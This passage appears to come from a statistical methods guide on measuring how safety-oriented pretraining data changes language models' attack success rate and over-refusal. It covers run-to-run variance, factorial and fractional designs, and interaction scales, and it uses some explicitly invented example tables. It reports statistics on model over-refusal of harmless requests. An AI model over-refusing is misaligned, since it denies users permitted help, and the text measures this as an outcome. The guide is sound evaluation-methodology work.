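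The shares also depend on which recipes are compared. DataDecide's recipes were not designed to make models safer, and the recipe would probably account for a larger share in a set that included strong safety interventions. The standard deviations for the pretraining run and the post-training seed are therefore more useful than the shares for planning a different experiment.

The post-training share measures only the effect of the order of the examples. When the researchers replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public data, the mean vulnerability of models from one recipe fell from 49% to 25%, a much larger change than any seed produced.

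### What one model says about its recipe

The mean vulnerability of a single model estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, which includes variation from both pretraining and post-training. This error is about as large as the typical difference between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The order was reversed 45% of the time for recipes whose averages were less than 1 point apart, and less than 1% of the time for recipes at least 8 points apart.

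Training more models reduces the error, but it matters which stage the developer repeats. If σ<sub>B</sub> is the standard deviation from pretraining and σ<sub>P</sub> the one from post-training, then with n<sub>B</sub> base models, each post-trained n<sub>P</sub> times, the squared standard error is

σ<sub>B</sub>²/n<sub>B</sub> + σ<sub>P</sub>²/(n<sub>B</sub>n<sub>P</sub>).

Repeating post-training reduces only the second term. The table gives the resulting standard errors in points.

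| Base models per recipe | Post-trained once | Post-trained twice | Post-trained four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two base models post-trained once each give a smaller error than one base model post-trained four times, but repeating pretraining takes much more compute. Pretraining one of these models took about 745 GPU-hours on H200 processors, compared with about 30 for post-training and less than 2 for generating and judging the answers.

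Adding requests beyond a couple of thousand reduces the total error very little. Suppose a model's ASR is 20% and the developer samples one answer to each of 2,000 independent requests. The sampling error is 0.9 points, and combining it with the 3.44 points of variation between identical training runs gives a total error of 3.55 points. With 20,000 requests, the total is still 3.45 points.

### Over-refusal and the choice of judge

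Chance matters even more for over-refusal. On 1,774 harmless requests, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance in how often models refused, and the data recipe for 12%. The standard error for one model was 4.51 points, and reducing it to 2 would take six base models per recipe.

An experiment that trains one model per recipe can therefore detect only large changes in over-refusal. The smaller models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, differed by at most 3.6 points. If identical runs of those models vary as much as the runs in this experiment, such differences could easily be due to chance.

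The variance shares on harmful requests depend on the judge model. With Qwen3Guard as the judge instead, the recipe accounted for only 23% of the variance and the pretraining run for 49%. The standard error for one model changed less, from 3.44 to 3.02 points.

### Using the same seed again

Chang and colleagues' reruns suggest that training both recipes with the same seed does little to remove random differences between the two models. They pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more, using its original seed, data order and initial weights. By the end of a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original model's as those of a model trained with a different seed. In a separate test, three runs started in this way had slightly different weights after a single training step, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. These differences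 grow as training continues.

The reruns did not reproduce the original's pattern of failures either. The researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse each request, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Pair of models trained on the same recipe | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
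| Separate pretraining runs with the same seed | 0.844 |
| Separate pretraining runs with different seeds | 0.814 |

Two runs with the same seed were only slightly more alike than two runs with different seeds. These correlations measure which requests a model fails on, not its average failure rate, but there is little reason to expect the averages to match much better. Because separate runs fail on different requests, scores on a test with only a few kinds of request will probably vary more between runs than scores on a broad one.

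### Checking the steps in *Safety Pretraining*

The 3.44-point figure allows a rough check of the stepwise series from Maini and colleagues, who appear to have trained one model per step. The standard error of a difference between two single models is the square root of 2 times that of either model, or about 4.9 points. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard errors.

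| Step | Change in ASR, in points | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +5.0 | 1.0 |
| Adding rephrased pages | −10.2 | 2.1 |
| Adding refusal dialogues | −8.5 | 1.7 |
| Adding moral education | −5.1 | 1.0 |

(The table leaves out the tag step, which changed more than the pretraining data.)

Only the 10.2-point step is about two standard errors, and it is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only step. If none of the interventions had any effect, the chance of at least one of the four steps being this large could be as high as 14%.

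Neighboring steps also share a model, so one unlucky run can make filtering look more harmful and rephrasing more helpful than they are. If the filtered model's ASR happened to be 3.4 points above the average for its recipe, the true effect of filtering would be an increase of 1.6 points rather than 5.0, and adding rephrased pages would lower ASR by 6.8 points rather than 10.2.

The evidence for the combination of interventions is much stronger than the evidence for each part. ASR fell by 18.8 points, or 3.9 standard errors, from the raw-data model to the model with moral education, so the combination very likely works.

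The standard error in this check comes from different models and a different test, so the correct figure could be higher or lower. The *Safety Pretraining* models are larger and were trained on six times as many tokens. Their ASR was measured after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which adds another source of variation.

On the other hand, WildGuard counted too many answers as failures. In an audit of 383 answers, it labeled 55% as failures, while human labelers labeled 30%. If correcting for this shrinks the variation between models in the same proportion, the standard error for one model would be about 1.9 points, and even the 5-point steps would be close to two standard errors of the difference between two models.

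Variation also changes with model size. Among twelve models trained on one recipe, mean vulnerability ranged over about 6 points at 1 billion parameters but 14 points at 300 million. The check therefore shows only that nobody can rule out chance as the cause of the smaller steps without repeating some of the runs.

### Estimating the variation in a new experiment

The best solution is to measure the variation with the models and tests the experiment will use. A developer can train one or two configurations several times each, with a new seed for every run. Each run should go through the whole process, including post-training and any benign fine-tuning, because chance affects every stage.

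Suppose a developer trains two configurations three times each and gets these invented results.

| Configuration | ASR in each run | Mean | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 36%, 41%, 40% | 39% | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 |
| All interventions | 18%, 24%, 21% | 21% | 9 + 9 + 0 = 18 |

To pool the variance, the developer adds the sums of squares and divides by the number of runs minus the number of configurations. The pooled variance is 32/4 = 8, so the standard deviation between runs is about 2.8 points. The difference between two single models trained on different recipes would have a standard error of √(2 × 8) = 4 points.

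The 18-point difference between the two configurations does not affect this estimate, because the developer compares each run only with others on the same recipe. However, pooling assumes that ASR varies by about the same amount between runs of each configuration. This assumption fails if one configuration has an ASR close to zero, where there is little room to vary, so it makes sense to repeat configurations at both ends of the expected range.

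Six runs still give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval in this example is 1.7 to 8.1 points.

The developer can also train many configurations twice. For each pair, half the squared difference estimates the variance, and the developer averages these estimates over all the pairs. Two runs with ASRs of 30% and 34% give a variance estimate of 16/2 = 8. One pair gives a very imprecise estimate, but with twelve pairs, the interval around an estimated standard deviation of 2.8 points would run from about 2.0 to 4.7. The second runs also make the comparison between configurations more precise.

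To find out which stage to repeat, the developer can post-train some of the base models twice. Differences between the two post-trained versions of a base model show the variation from post-training, and any additional variation between base models comes from pretraining.

### Runs that go wrong

These calculations work best when results spread fairly evenly around an average, but sometimes one run differs greatly from the rest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across most runs. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers, and their training loss had suddenly spiked.

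Even when average accuracy was similar, the models often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that separate runs fail on different requests. But the study tested base models on ordinary multiple-choice questions and measures of gender bias, so it doesn't show how much refusals vary.

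Fine-tuning can also produce outliers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs reached accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had spent weeks trying new training corpora and interpreting differences in accuracy that were all smaller than the 7.7-point range between these runs.

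A developer should therefore check the training loss of every run and set one rule, for all configurations, for what counts as a failed run before seeing any ASR. Dropping a run because its ASR looks odd would make the variation seem smaller than it is, and could easily favor the intervention the developer hoped would work.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs per recipe needed to detect a difference Δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

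n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)².

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The numbers below use the 3.44 points from Chang and colleagues as σ.

| True difference in ASR | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 |
| 10 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 10 |
| 3 points | 28 |

The formula treats σ as known, so a developer who has estimated it from a few repeats needs somewhat more runs. Halving the difference to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs, so studying small effects one pair of recipes at a time takes very many runs. A factorial experiment needs fewer because every run helps to estimate the effect of every factor.

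## Full factorial experiments and how to read interactions

In a full factorial experiment, a developer trains at least one model for every combination of factor levels, and can therefore measure interactions as well as main effects.

Factorial experiments come from agriculture. Ronald Fisher recommended them in 1926 and explained their logic in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), which Frank Yates recommends as a starting point in his manual, *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) compares two long-running trials at Rothamsted, an English research station. In the wheat trial, the estimated effect of a mineral fertilizer depended mostly on a single pair of plots. The barley trial included all combinations of the main fertilizers, so almost the whole field contributed to each comparison. Later experimenters often used a simpler scheme: no fertilizer,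 then nitrogen, then nitrogen with phosphate, then both with potash. *Safety Pretraining* uses a similar stepwise series.

### Effects as differences between averages

Suppose a developer tests rephrasing and refusal data in all four combinations and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration. In the two factor columns, +1 means on and −1 means off. The last column is the product of those two columns.

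| Configuration | ASR | Rephrasing | Refusals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rephrasing only | 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refusals only | 28% | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | 24% | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The main effect of rephrasing is the average ASR of the rows marked +1 in its column minus the average of the rows marked −1, which is 27 − 34 = −7 points. For refusals it is 26 − 35 = −9 points. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) defines every factorial effect this way, as the average of one half of the configurations minus the average of the other half. The same rule applied to the product column gives 32 − 29 = +3 points.

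This +3 is half of what people usually mean by an interaction. Rephrasing lowers ASR by 10 points alone and by 4 points when refusals are present, so its effect changes by 6 points. Yates halved the difference so that main effects and interactions would have the same standard error, but the full 6 points are easier to interpret. Because a lower ASR is better, a positive interaction means the two interventions overlap. Together they lower ASR by 16 points, whereas their separate reductions add up to 22.

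With more factors, it is convenient to fit all the effects at once with a regression:

y = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + Σ β<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub> + ε.

Here y is the ASR of one run, x<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1 for factor i, the second sum covers every pair of factors, and ε is run-to-run variation. Switching a factor on changes x<sub>i</sub> by 2, so its main effect is 2β<sub>i</sub>. The interaction, as a full difference of differences, is 4β<sub>ij</sub>. The example gives

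ASR = 30.5 − 3.5x<sub>1</sub> − 4.5x<sub>2</sub> + 1.5x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>.

Many researchers code off as 0 instead of −1. The same four results then give 40 − 10x<sub>1</sub> − 12x<sub>2</sub> + 6x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and the coefficient for rephrasing is its effect without refusals, not its main effect. Readers therefore need to know the coding to interpret a published coefficient. Halved interactions cause similar confusion. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested combinations of five changes to the architecture and training of small language models. The largest pairwise interaction was 0.012, which, as the paper explains, means that one change alters the benefit of another by twice that, about 0.024.

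The standard errors follow from the number of runs in each average. If N runs are split evenly and each has standard deviation σ, a main effect compares N/2 runs with N/2 others, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 runs each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. N is the number of training runs, not the number of answers, because the same random variation in training affects all of a model's answers.

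### Dividing the credit

A stepwise series would divide the 16-point reduction differently depending on which intervention came first.

| Order | Points credited to rephrasing | Points credited to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing first | 10 | 6 |
| Refusals first | 4 | 12 |
| Average of the two orders | 7 | 9 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley value, game theory's rule for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. With two factors, they are the same size as the main effects, and they always add up to the total. Yates had noticed this in fertilizer trials, where the response to two fertilizers together equals the sum of their main effects, whatever the interaction.

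With three factors, main effects and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose three interventions lower ASR by 12 points when all are present and do nothing otherwise. Each factor has an effect in only one of the four settings of the other two, so its main effect is 12/4 = 3 points, and the three main effects add up to 9. The Shapley value averages a factor's effect over the six orders in which the factors can be added. Each factor is added last in two of those orders and lowers ASR by 12 points only then, so its Shapley value is 12 × 2/6 = 4 points, and the three values add up to 12.

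The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it can mislead a developer who is deciding what to drop. In the two-by-two example, rephrasing has a Shapley value of 7 points, but removing it from the full recipe raises ASR by 4.

### Interactions on different scales

The 6-point interaction depends on measuring effects as differences in percentage points. A developer could also use ratios or log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share of harmful requests the model complies with divided by the share it doesn't.

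| Scale | Rephrasing alone | Rephrasing with refusals present | ASR with both if there were no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −10 | −4 | 18% |
| Ratio | × 0.75 | × 0.86 | 21% |
| Log-odds | −0.44 | −0.21 | 20% |

The interaction is about 0.23 in log-odds. The observed ASR of 24% is higher than all three values in the last column, so the interventions overlap on every scale. If the ASR had been 20%, the interventions would still overlap slightly in percentage points, but they would have no interaction in log-odds and would work better together than expected in ratios.

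In real data too, the sign of an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone, and 4.5% with both. Smoking added 0.84 percentage points to the risk without asbestos and 3.83 points with it, a strong positive interaction. But it multiplied the risk by 8.6 without asbestos and by only 6.7 with it, so the interaction is negative when measured in ratios.

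If two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting an interaction on some scale is therefore uninteresting, because it means only that both factors have an effect. The exception is an intervention that helps in one setting and harms in another. For example, the forum posts studied by Li, Chen and colleagues made an uncorrected model more toxic but a corrected one less toxic. Changing the scale cannot remove this kind of interaction, because an increase on one scale is an increase on every other.

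For most decisions about a data recipe, percentage points are the best choice because they translate directly into the number of harmful answers prevented. VanderWeele and Knol make this argument with the example of a drug in short supply. It raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group, but 100 doses cure three extra people there and five in the second. Similarly, a developer who can add refusals to only one of two models should compare the reductions in percentage points, weighted by how many harmful requests each model receives.

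Ratios make more sense when safeguards act one after another. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on neurodevelopmental disorders, recommends a multiplicative scale when early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later factors act on that group. Suppose a separate filter catches half of the harmful answers from every model in the two-by-two example. The four rates fall to 20%, 15%, 14% and 12%, and the interaction shrinks from 6 points to 3, although the models have not changed. The ratios stay the same, but they depend on whether the developer counts compliance or non-compliance. Rephrasing alone cuts compliance by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, but raises non-compliance by only a sixth, from 60% to 70%.

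Log-odds don't have this problem, since counting the opposite outcome only reverses the sign. They also keep a regression's predictions between 0% and 100%, which helps when the configurations range from very unsafe to very safe or when a developer wants to compare an easy set of attacks with a hard one. But few people can picture what a change of 0.23 in log-odds means. A developer should choose one scale before seeing the results and also report the ASR of every configuration, so that readers can calculate the results on other scales.

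### Rates close to zero

When rates are near zero, interventions can appear to overlap if their effects are measured in percentage points. Ratios and log-odds avoid this problem, but they magnify very small differences. A drop from 2% to 1% is about 0.7 in log-odds, the same as a drop from 40% to 25%. On a test with 500 requests, the drop from 2% to 1% is a difference of only five answers. If a model gives no harmful answers at all, its log-odds are undefined.

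Judging errors also become more important because they can create an apparent interaction. Suppose the true ASR is 8% with neither intervention, 4% with either one and 2% with both, so each intervention halves ASR whether or not the other is present. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the measured rates are about 9.8%, 5.9% and 4.0%. Each intervention then seems to reduce ASR by 40% alone but by only 33% when the other is present.

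Even with a perfect judge, one effective intervention can make another harder to detect. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) calculated that if two treatments' effects combine as ratios, a stronger first treatment always lowers the trial's power to detect the second, because fewer bad outcomes remain to prevent. So if refusals work better than expected, a developer may need more runs, or harder attacks, to find out whether rephrasing has any effect.

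### Precision in the twelve-configuration experiment

The experiment planned earlier handles the original harmful documents in three ways (kept, kept with tags, or removed), each with or without rephrasing and with or without refusal data. Training each of the twelve configurations twice takes 24 runs. The table uses σ = 3.44 points, the run-to-run standard deviation from Chang and colleagues.

| Estimate | Runs compared | Standard error, in points |
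|---|---|---|
| Effect of rephrasing, averaged over everything else | 12 with 12 | 1.4 |
| Effect of tags compared with leaving the text unmarked | 8 with 8 | 1.7 |
| Effect of rephrasing when refusals are present | 6 with 6 | 2.0 |
| Change in the effect of rephrasing when refusals are added | Four groups of 6 | 2.8 |
| Change in the effect of tags when refusals are added | Four groups of 4 | 3.4 |

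Comparisons involving tags are less precise because they leave out the eight runs in which the harmful documents were removed. A factor with three levels needs two columns in the regression instead of one.

If the true effects were those in the two-by-two example, this experiment would almost certainly detect the 7-point main effect of rephrasing, which is five times its standard error. It would have only about an even chance of finding the 6-point interaction statistically significant. Halving the interaction's standard error, from 2.8 to 1.4 points, would take four times as many runs (96).

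Smaller interactions are much harder to find. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that an interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is also twice as large, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4² = 16 times the sample. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. Estimates of it that reach significance will, on average, be more than three times its true size.

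*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2019) gives a factor of 8 for the same problem. It compares the interaction with the effect of one treatment when the other is absent. That effect uses half of the data, so its standard error is already √2 times that of the effect averaged over both settings of the other treatment.

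Training every configuration twice also leaves 12 degrees of freedom for estimating σ from the experiment itself, about the number Yates considered desirable unless the effects are large.

The same formula gives a rough check on published two-by-two experiments. With one run per configuration, the standard error of an interaction is 4σ/√4 = 2σ, or 6.9 points if σ is again 3.44. In the experiment on safety verdicts by Li, Tang and colleagues, adding verdicts to pretraining lowered the success rate of the prefilling attack by 7 points when post-training had no verdicts and by 12 points when it did. That 5-point difference is smaller than its standard error. After benign fine-tuning, verdicts in pretraining raised the attack success rate by 3 points when post-training had no verdicts and lowered it by 19 points when it did. This 22-point interaction is more than three standard errors, so it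 is probably real, unless their models vary much more between runs than those Chang and colleagues tested.

### Changing one thing at a time

A developer with four on/off factors could instead train a baseline and four models that each add one intervention. If N runs are split equally, each of the five configurations gets N/5. The variance of each estimated effect is then 2σ²/(N/5) = 10σ²/N, compared with 4σ²/N for a main effect in the full factorial experiment. The variance is 2.5 times as large because each comparison uses only two-fifths of the runs. Giving the baseline twice as many runs as each of the other configurations lowers the ratio to 2.25.

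The advantage grows with the number of factors. For k factors and equal numbers of runs, the variance of each estimated effect is smaller by a factor of (k + 1)/2. Yates illustrates the seven-factor case with seven light objects weighed on a scale that needs a zero correction. Weighing each object separately takes eight weighings, including one for the zero correction. Weighing them in carefully chosen groups also takes eight, but every weighing then helps determine every weight, so the variance of each estimated weight is a quarter as large.

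The effects of interventions may not add up the way weights do. In the two-by-two example, a one-at-a-time experiment would find reductions of 10 and 12 points, which suggest an ASR of 18% for the combination, but the true figure is 24%. Fixing the other factors at a different level changes the error without removing it. In a trial on peas, Yates found that nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 48 pounds without potash and by 20 pounds with it. An experimenter who had put potash on every plot before testing nitrogen would have concluded that nitrogen hardly mattered.

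A full factorial experiment needs at least 16 runs for four factors, whereas an experiment that changes one factor at a time needs only five. Fractional designs use fewer than 16 runs by leaving out some combinations.

### Averages over recipes nobody would use

Critics of factorial experiments object that a main effect averages over combinations of conditions that may never occur in practice. In the twelve-configuration experiment, a third of the weight in the main effect of rephrasing comes from models trained on unmarked harmful text. If the developer has already ruled out training on such text, the results from those models shouldn't influence the decision.

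Muralidharan and colleagues make this objection about field experiments in economics. Of 27 factorial experiments published in five leading journals, 19 left interactions out of their main analysis. Muralidharan and colleagues reanalyzed the 15 of these for which they had data, this time including the interactions. Of the 55 estimates that had been statistically significant, 29 no longer were. This is partly because the new estimates use fewer observations and are less precise, but about a quarter of all the estimates also changed sign.

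Sengupta's experiment includes a similar case with language models. One of the five changes, a gate in the attention layers, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model. Its average effect across the combinations tested was close to zero. A developer can't tell from either figure whether to remove the gate from the model with all five changes, and Sengupta notes that nobody trained a model with only the other four.

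The best reply is to report effects around the recipe the developer intends to use. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) starts from the effect of a factor at one setting of the others, then defines broader effects as weighted averages of these. The ordinary main effect gives every setting the same weight, but a developer can choose other weights. For example, giving no weight to the four configurations with unmarked harmful text raises the standard error of the rephrasing effect only from 1.4 to 1.7 points.

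Narrowing the question further requires more runs for the same precision. The table compares ways of estimating one factor's effect in an experiment with four on/off factors, using the same total number of runs for each.

| Estimate | Variance relative to a main effect |
|---|---|
| Main effect from the full factorial experiment | 1 |
| Effect in the intended recipe, from training that recipe and four versions that each lack one component | 2.5 |
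| Effect in the intended recipe, from the factorial experiment, assuming that factors interact only in pairs | 4 |
| The same, allowing every possible interaction | 8 |

If the recipe is settled and the only question is which components could be dropped, removing one component at a time is more precise than a full factorial experiment. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly recommend testing policies by comparing each treatment with the status quo and leaving out the combinations. But a developer who is still choosing among recipes doesn't yet know which one to build the comparisons around. If an early result changes the plan, the runs from a factorial experiment remain useful, while most of the one-at-a-time comparisons concern the wrong recipe.

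Researchers also disagree about what to do when an interaction might exist but isn't statistically significant. Yates's pea trial had a possible interaction like this, and he advised using the average effects unless the interaction appeared consistently in other trials. Muralidharan and colleagues warn against letting a significance test decide, because most experiments have too little power to detect interactions, and a developer who leaves them out of the analysis will be too confident about the effect in any particular recipe.

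In the twelve-configuration experiment, the developer can estimate the effect of rephrasing when refusals are present from either the overall average, with a standard error of 1.4 points, or only the runs with refusals, with a standard error of 2.0. The overall average is off by half of the interaction, but it still has the lower expected squared error if the true interaction is smaller than about 2.8 points. A developer who has good reason to expect two interventions to overlap, as with refusals and moral education text on the same topics, should use the runs that match the intended recipe and accept the wider interval.

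## Fractional factorial experiments: fewer runs and what they leave unresolved

In a fractional factorial experiment, a developer trains models for only some of the possible configurations, chosen so that every main effect can still be estimated. With four on/off factors, eight of the 16 configurations are enough. The drawback is aliasing, which means that some effects share one estimate and no analysis of those eight models can separate them.

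### Choosing eight configurations out of sixteen

Suppose the factors are rephrased pages (R), refusal dialogues (F), moral education text (M) and tags (T). The original harmful documents stay in the corpus in every run, because tags do nothing without them. This experiment therefore can't show whether to remove those documents. As in the twelve-configuration plan, ordinary safe text replaces any missing component.

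The developer first lists all eight combinations of R, F and M, with +1 for on and −1 for off. A full factorial experiment would train two models for each combination, one with tags and one without. The half design trains only one model per combination and sets the tags by the rule T = R × F × M. With rephrasing on and the other two off, the product is (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1, so that model is trained with tags. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are invented and contain no chance variation.

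| Configuration | R | F | M | T | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 42% |
| 2. Rephrasing and tags | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 22% |
| 3. Refusals and tags | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 20% |
| 4. Rephrasing and refusals | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 28% |
| 5. Moral education and tags | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 28% |
| 6. Rephrasing and moral education | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 28% |
| 7. Refusals and moral education | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 26% |
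| 8. All four | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 14% |

The four models with refusals average 22% and the four without average 30%, so the main effect of refusals is −8 points. The comparison is fair because each group contains two models with rephrasing, two with moral education and two with tags. The same calculation gives −6 points for rephrasing, −4 for moral education and −10 for tags.

With a standard deviation between runs of 3.44 points, the figure from Chang and colleagues, each main effect has a standard error of 2.4 points. Training all 16 configurations once would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points.

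### Which effects share an estimate

Multiplying the R and F columns gives the column for the rephrasing-by-refusals interaction. In this design, that column is identical to the one for the moral-education-by-tags interaction. This follows from T = RFM. Multiplying both sides by M gives MT = RF, because M is always +1 or −1 and so M² = 1. The other aliases follow in the same way.

| Estimate | Also contains |
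|---|---|
| R | FMT |
| F | RMT |
| M | RFT |
| T | RFM |
| RF | MT |
| RM | FT |
| FM | RT |

Each estimate is the sum of the two effects in its row. In the example, the RF column gives 28 − 24 = +4 points, and the other two pair columns give zero. The 4 points could come from overlap between rephrasing and refusals, from overlap between moral education and tags, or from a little overlap in both pairs. The developer can't tell which explanation is right, but the choice of recipe depends on it. The table shows the ASR expected under each explanation if the developer removed one component from the full recipe, assuming that factors interact only in pairs.

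| Component removed | If rephrasing and refusals overlap | If moral education and tags overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% |
| Rephrasing | 16% | 20% |
| Refusals | 18% | 22% |
| Moral education | 18% | 14% |
| Tags | 24% | 20% |

Moral education is either useless in the full recipe or worth 4 points. Its main effect is −4 points in both cases.

A design's resolution summarizes how serious its aliasing is. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) defines it as the length of the shortest product of factors that equals +1 in every run, written as a Roman numeral. Multiplying both sides of T = RFM by T gives 1 = RFMT. This product has four letters, so the design has resolution IV.

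| Resolution | Main effects can share an estimate with | Pair interactions can share an estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Pair interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Interactions of three factors | Other pair interactions |
| V | Interactions of four factors | Interactions of three factors |

Resolution III is risky, as one of Rocke's examples shows. A filtration step at a new chemical plant took twice as long as at older plants, and engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs. Changing the temperature seemed to save 17 minutes, but that estimate also included the interaction between the water supply and the handling of caustic soda. Eight more runs separated the two and showed that temperature had an effect of less than half a minute, while the interaction accounted for nearly all of the apparent saving.

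### A repeated experiment with five switches

The best recent example with language models is Sengupta's experiment. Its factors are architecture and optimizer choices, not safety data, and its outcome is loss, the error in predicting the next token. Sengupta trained models with about 51 million active parameters (the ones used for any given token) on 300 million tokens of web text.

Five on/off factors give 32 configurations. Sengupta trained the 16 with one, three or five factors on, which form a resolution V design. Training each configuration with two seeds made 32 runs in total.

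| Factor | Average change in loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts: many small subnetworks, of which each token uses a few | −0.098 |
| Muon, a different optimizer | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of memory that replaces six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the output of attention | +0.002 |

Lower loss is better, and changes of less than about 0.004 could be due to chance. The expert models had about three times as many parameters in total, which may explain part of their gain.

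The main effects differed by at most 0.004 between seeds. Six of the ten pair estimates also exceeded the margin for chance. The largest, +0.012, was for Muon and Gated DeltaNet. If no three-factor interaction contributed to that estimate, the gains from these two overlapped. The gains from Muon and the gate overlapped about as much, while experts and extra normalization worked better together. The configuration with everything on had the lowest loss of the 16 at both seeds, and Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine.

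The gate is the exception, because pair interactions can't explain why it lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model but had almost no effect on average. The plain model, which has no factors on, isn't among the 16 configurations, but Sengupta trained it separately. The estimates from the 16 predict that adding the gate to it would raise the loss by about 0.001, which is off by 0.02, or about four standard errors. Interactions of three or more factors, taken together, therefore probably matter here, although a resolution V analysis assumes that they are negligible. Since the estimates can be off by 0.02 for a configuration outside the 16, they are a weak basis for deciding whether to remove the gate from the full model.

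Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single seed with Lenth's method, which needs no repeated runs. It assumes that most effects are zero and treats the typical size of the estimated effects as noise. This gave a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020, and by this estimate only the three largest main effects stood out from chance. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036. Lenth's method overestimated the noise because many of the effects were real. A developer testing safety data would probably have the same problem, since every component is included because someone expects it to work.

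Sengupta also had to fix a software error that let some models use information from the token they were supposed to predict, which made their loss far too low. Such errors are especially harmful in a small fractional design because every run contributes to every estimate. If one ASR in the eight-run example were wrong by 8 points, all four main-effect estimates and all three pair estimates would each shift by 2 points.

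### Repeating runs and adding new ones

Training the same eight configurations again makes every estimate more precise but doesn't remove the aliasing. The RF and MT columns are still identical, so the repeats improve the estimate of the sum of the two interactions (+4 in the example) without showing how much each contributes.

Running the other half of the design can separate the two interactions. This half uses the rule T = −RFM and consists of the four models with a single component and the four that lack only one. In these runs RF = −MT, so the RF column estimates the difference between the two interactions instead of their sum. If the sum and the difference are both +4, then RF is (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and MT is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, which means that rephrasing and refusals overlap. A difference of −4 would mean that moral education and tags overlap instead.

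The two halves together make up the full 16-run experiment, so a developer who starts with eight runs can add the other eight later and still use the first results. If a software update between the halves raises every ASR in the second half by the same amount, the estimated main effects and pair interactions don't change, because each half is balanced.

Reversing every factor, which turns on whatever was off and turns off whatever was on, is a common way to choose follow-up runs, but it fails for this design. It repeats the same eight configurations, because "none" and "all four" swap places and each pair becomes the opposite pair. *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs* (Li and Lin, 2003) reports that most popular statistics packages use this method. Reversing only one factor gives the other eight configurations.

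NIST describes an option that adds only four runs. The developer repeats the four configurations that lack rephrasing, this time with rephrasing switched on. This produces four new models: one with rephrasing alone, and three with the full recipe minus refusals, moral education or tags. The twelve runs together give separate estimates of all six pair interactions, provided that larger interactions are negligible. The three models that each omit one component are also among those a developer would most want to see before dropping a component.

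But the four extra runs do not make the main effects more precise. The twelve configurations are no longer balanced, so each main effect still has a standard error of 2.4 points. A pair interaction, measured as the change in one factor's effect when the other is switched on, has a standard error of 4.9 points. In the example, that change is 8 points, or 1.6 standard errors. With all 16 runs, it would be 2.3 standard errors.

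Adding a single model is usually not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The full recipe without moral education should have an ASR of 18% under one explanation and 14% under the other. That 4-point gap is smaller than the standard error of comparing the new model with either prediction, which is about 4.4 points.

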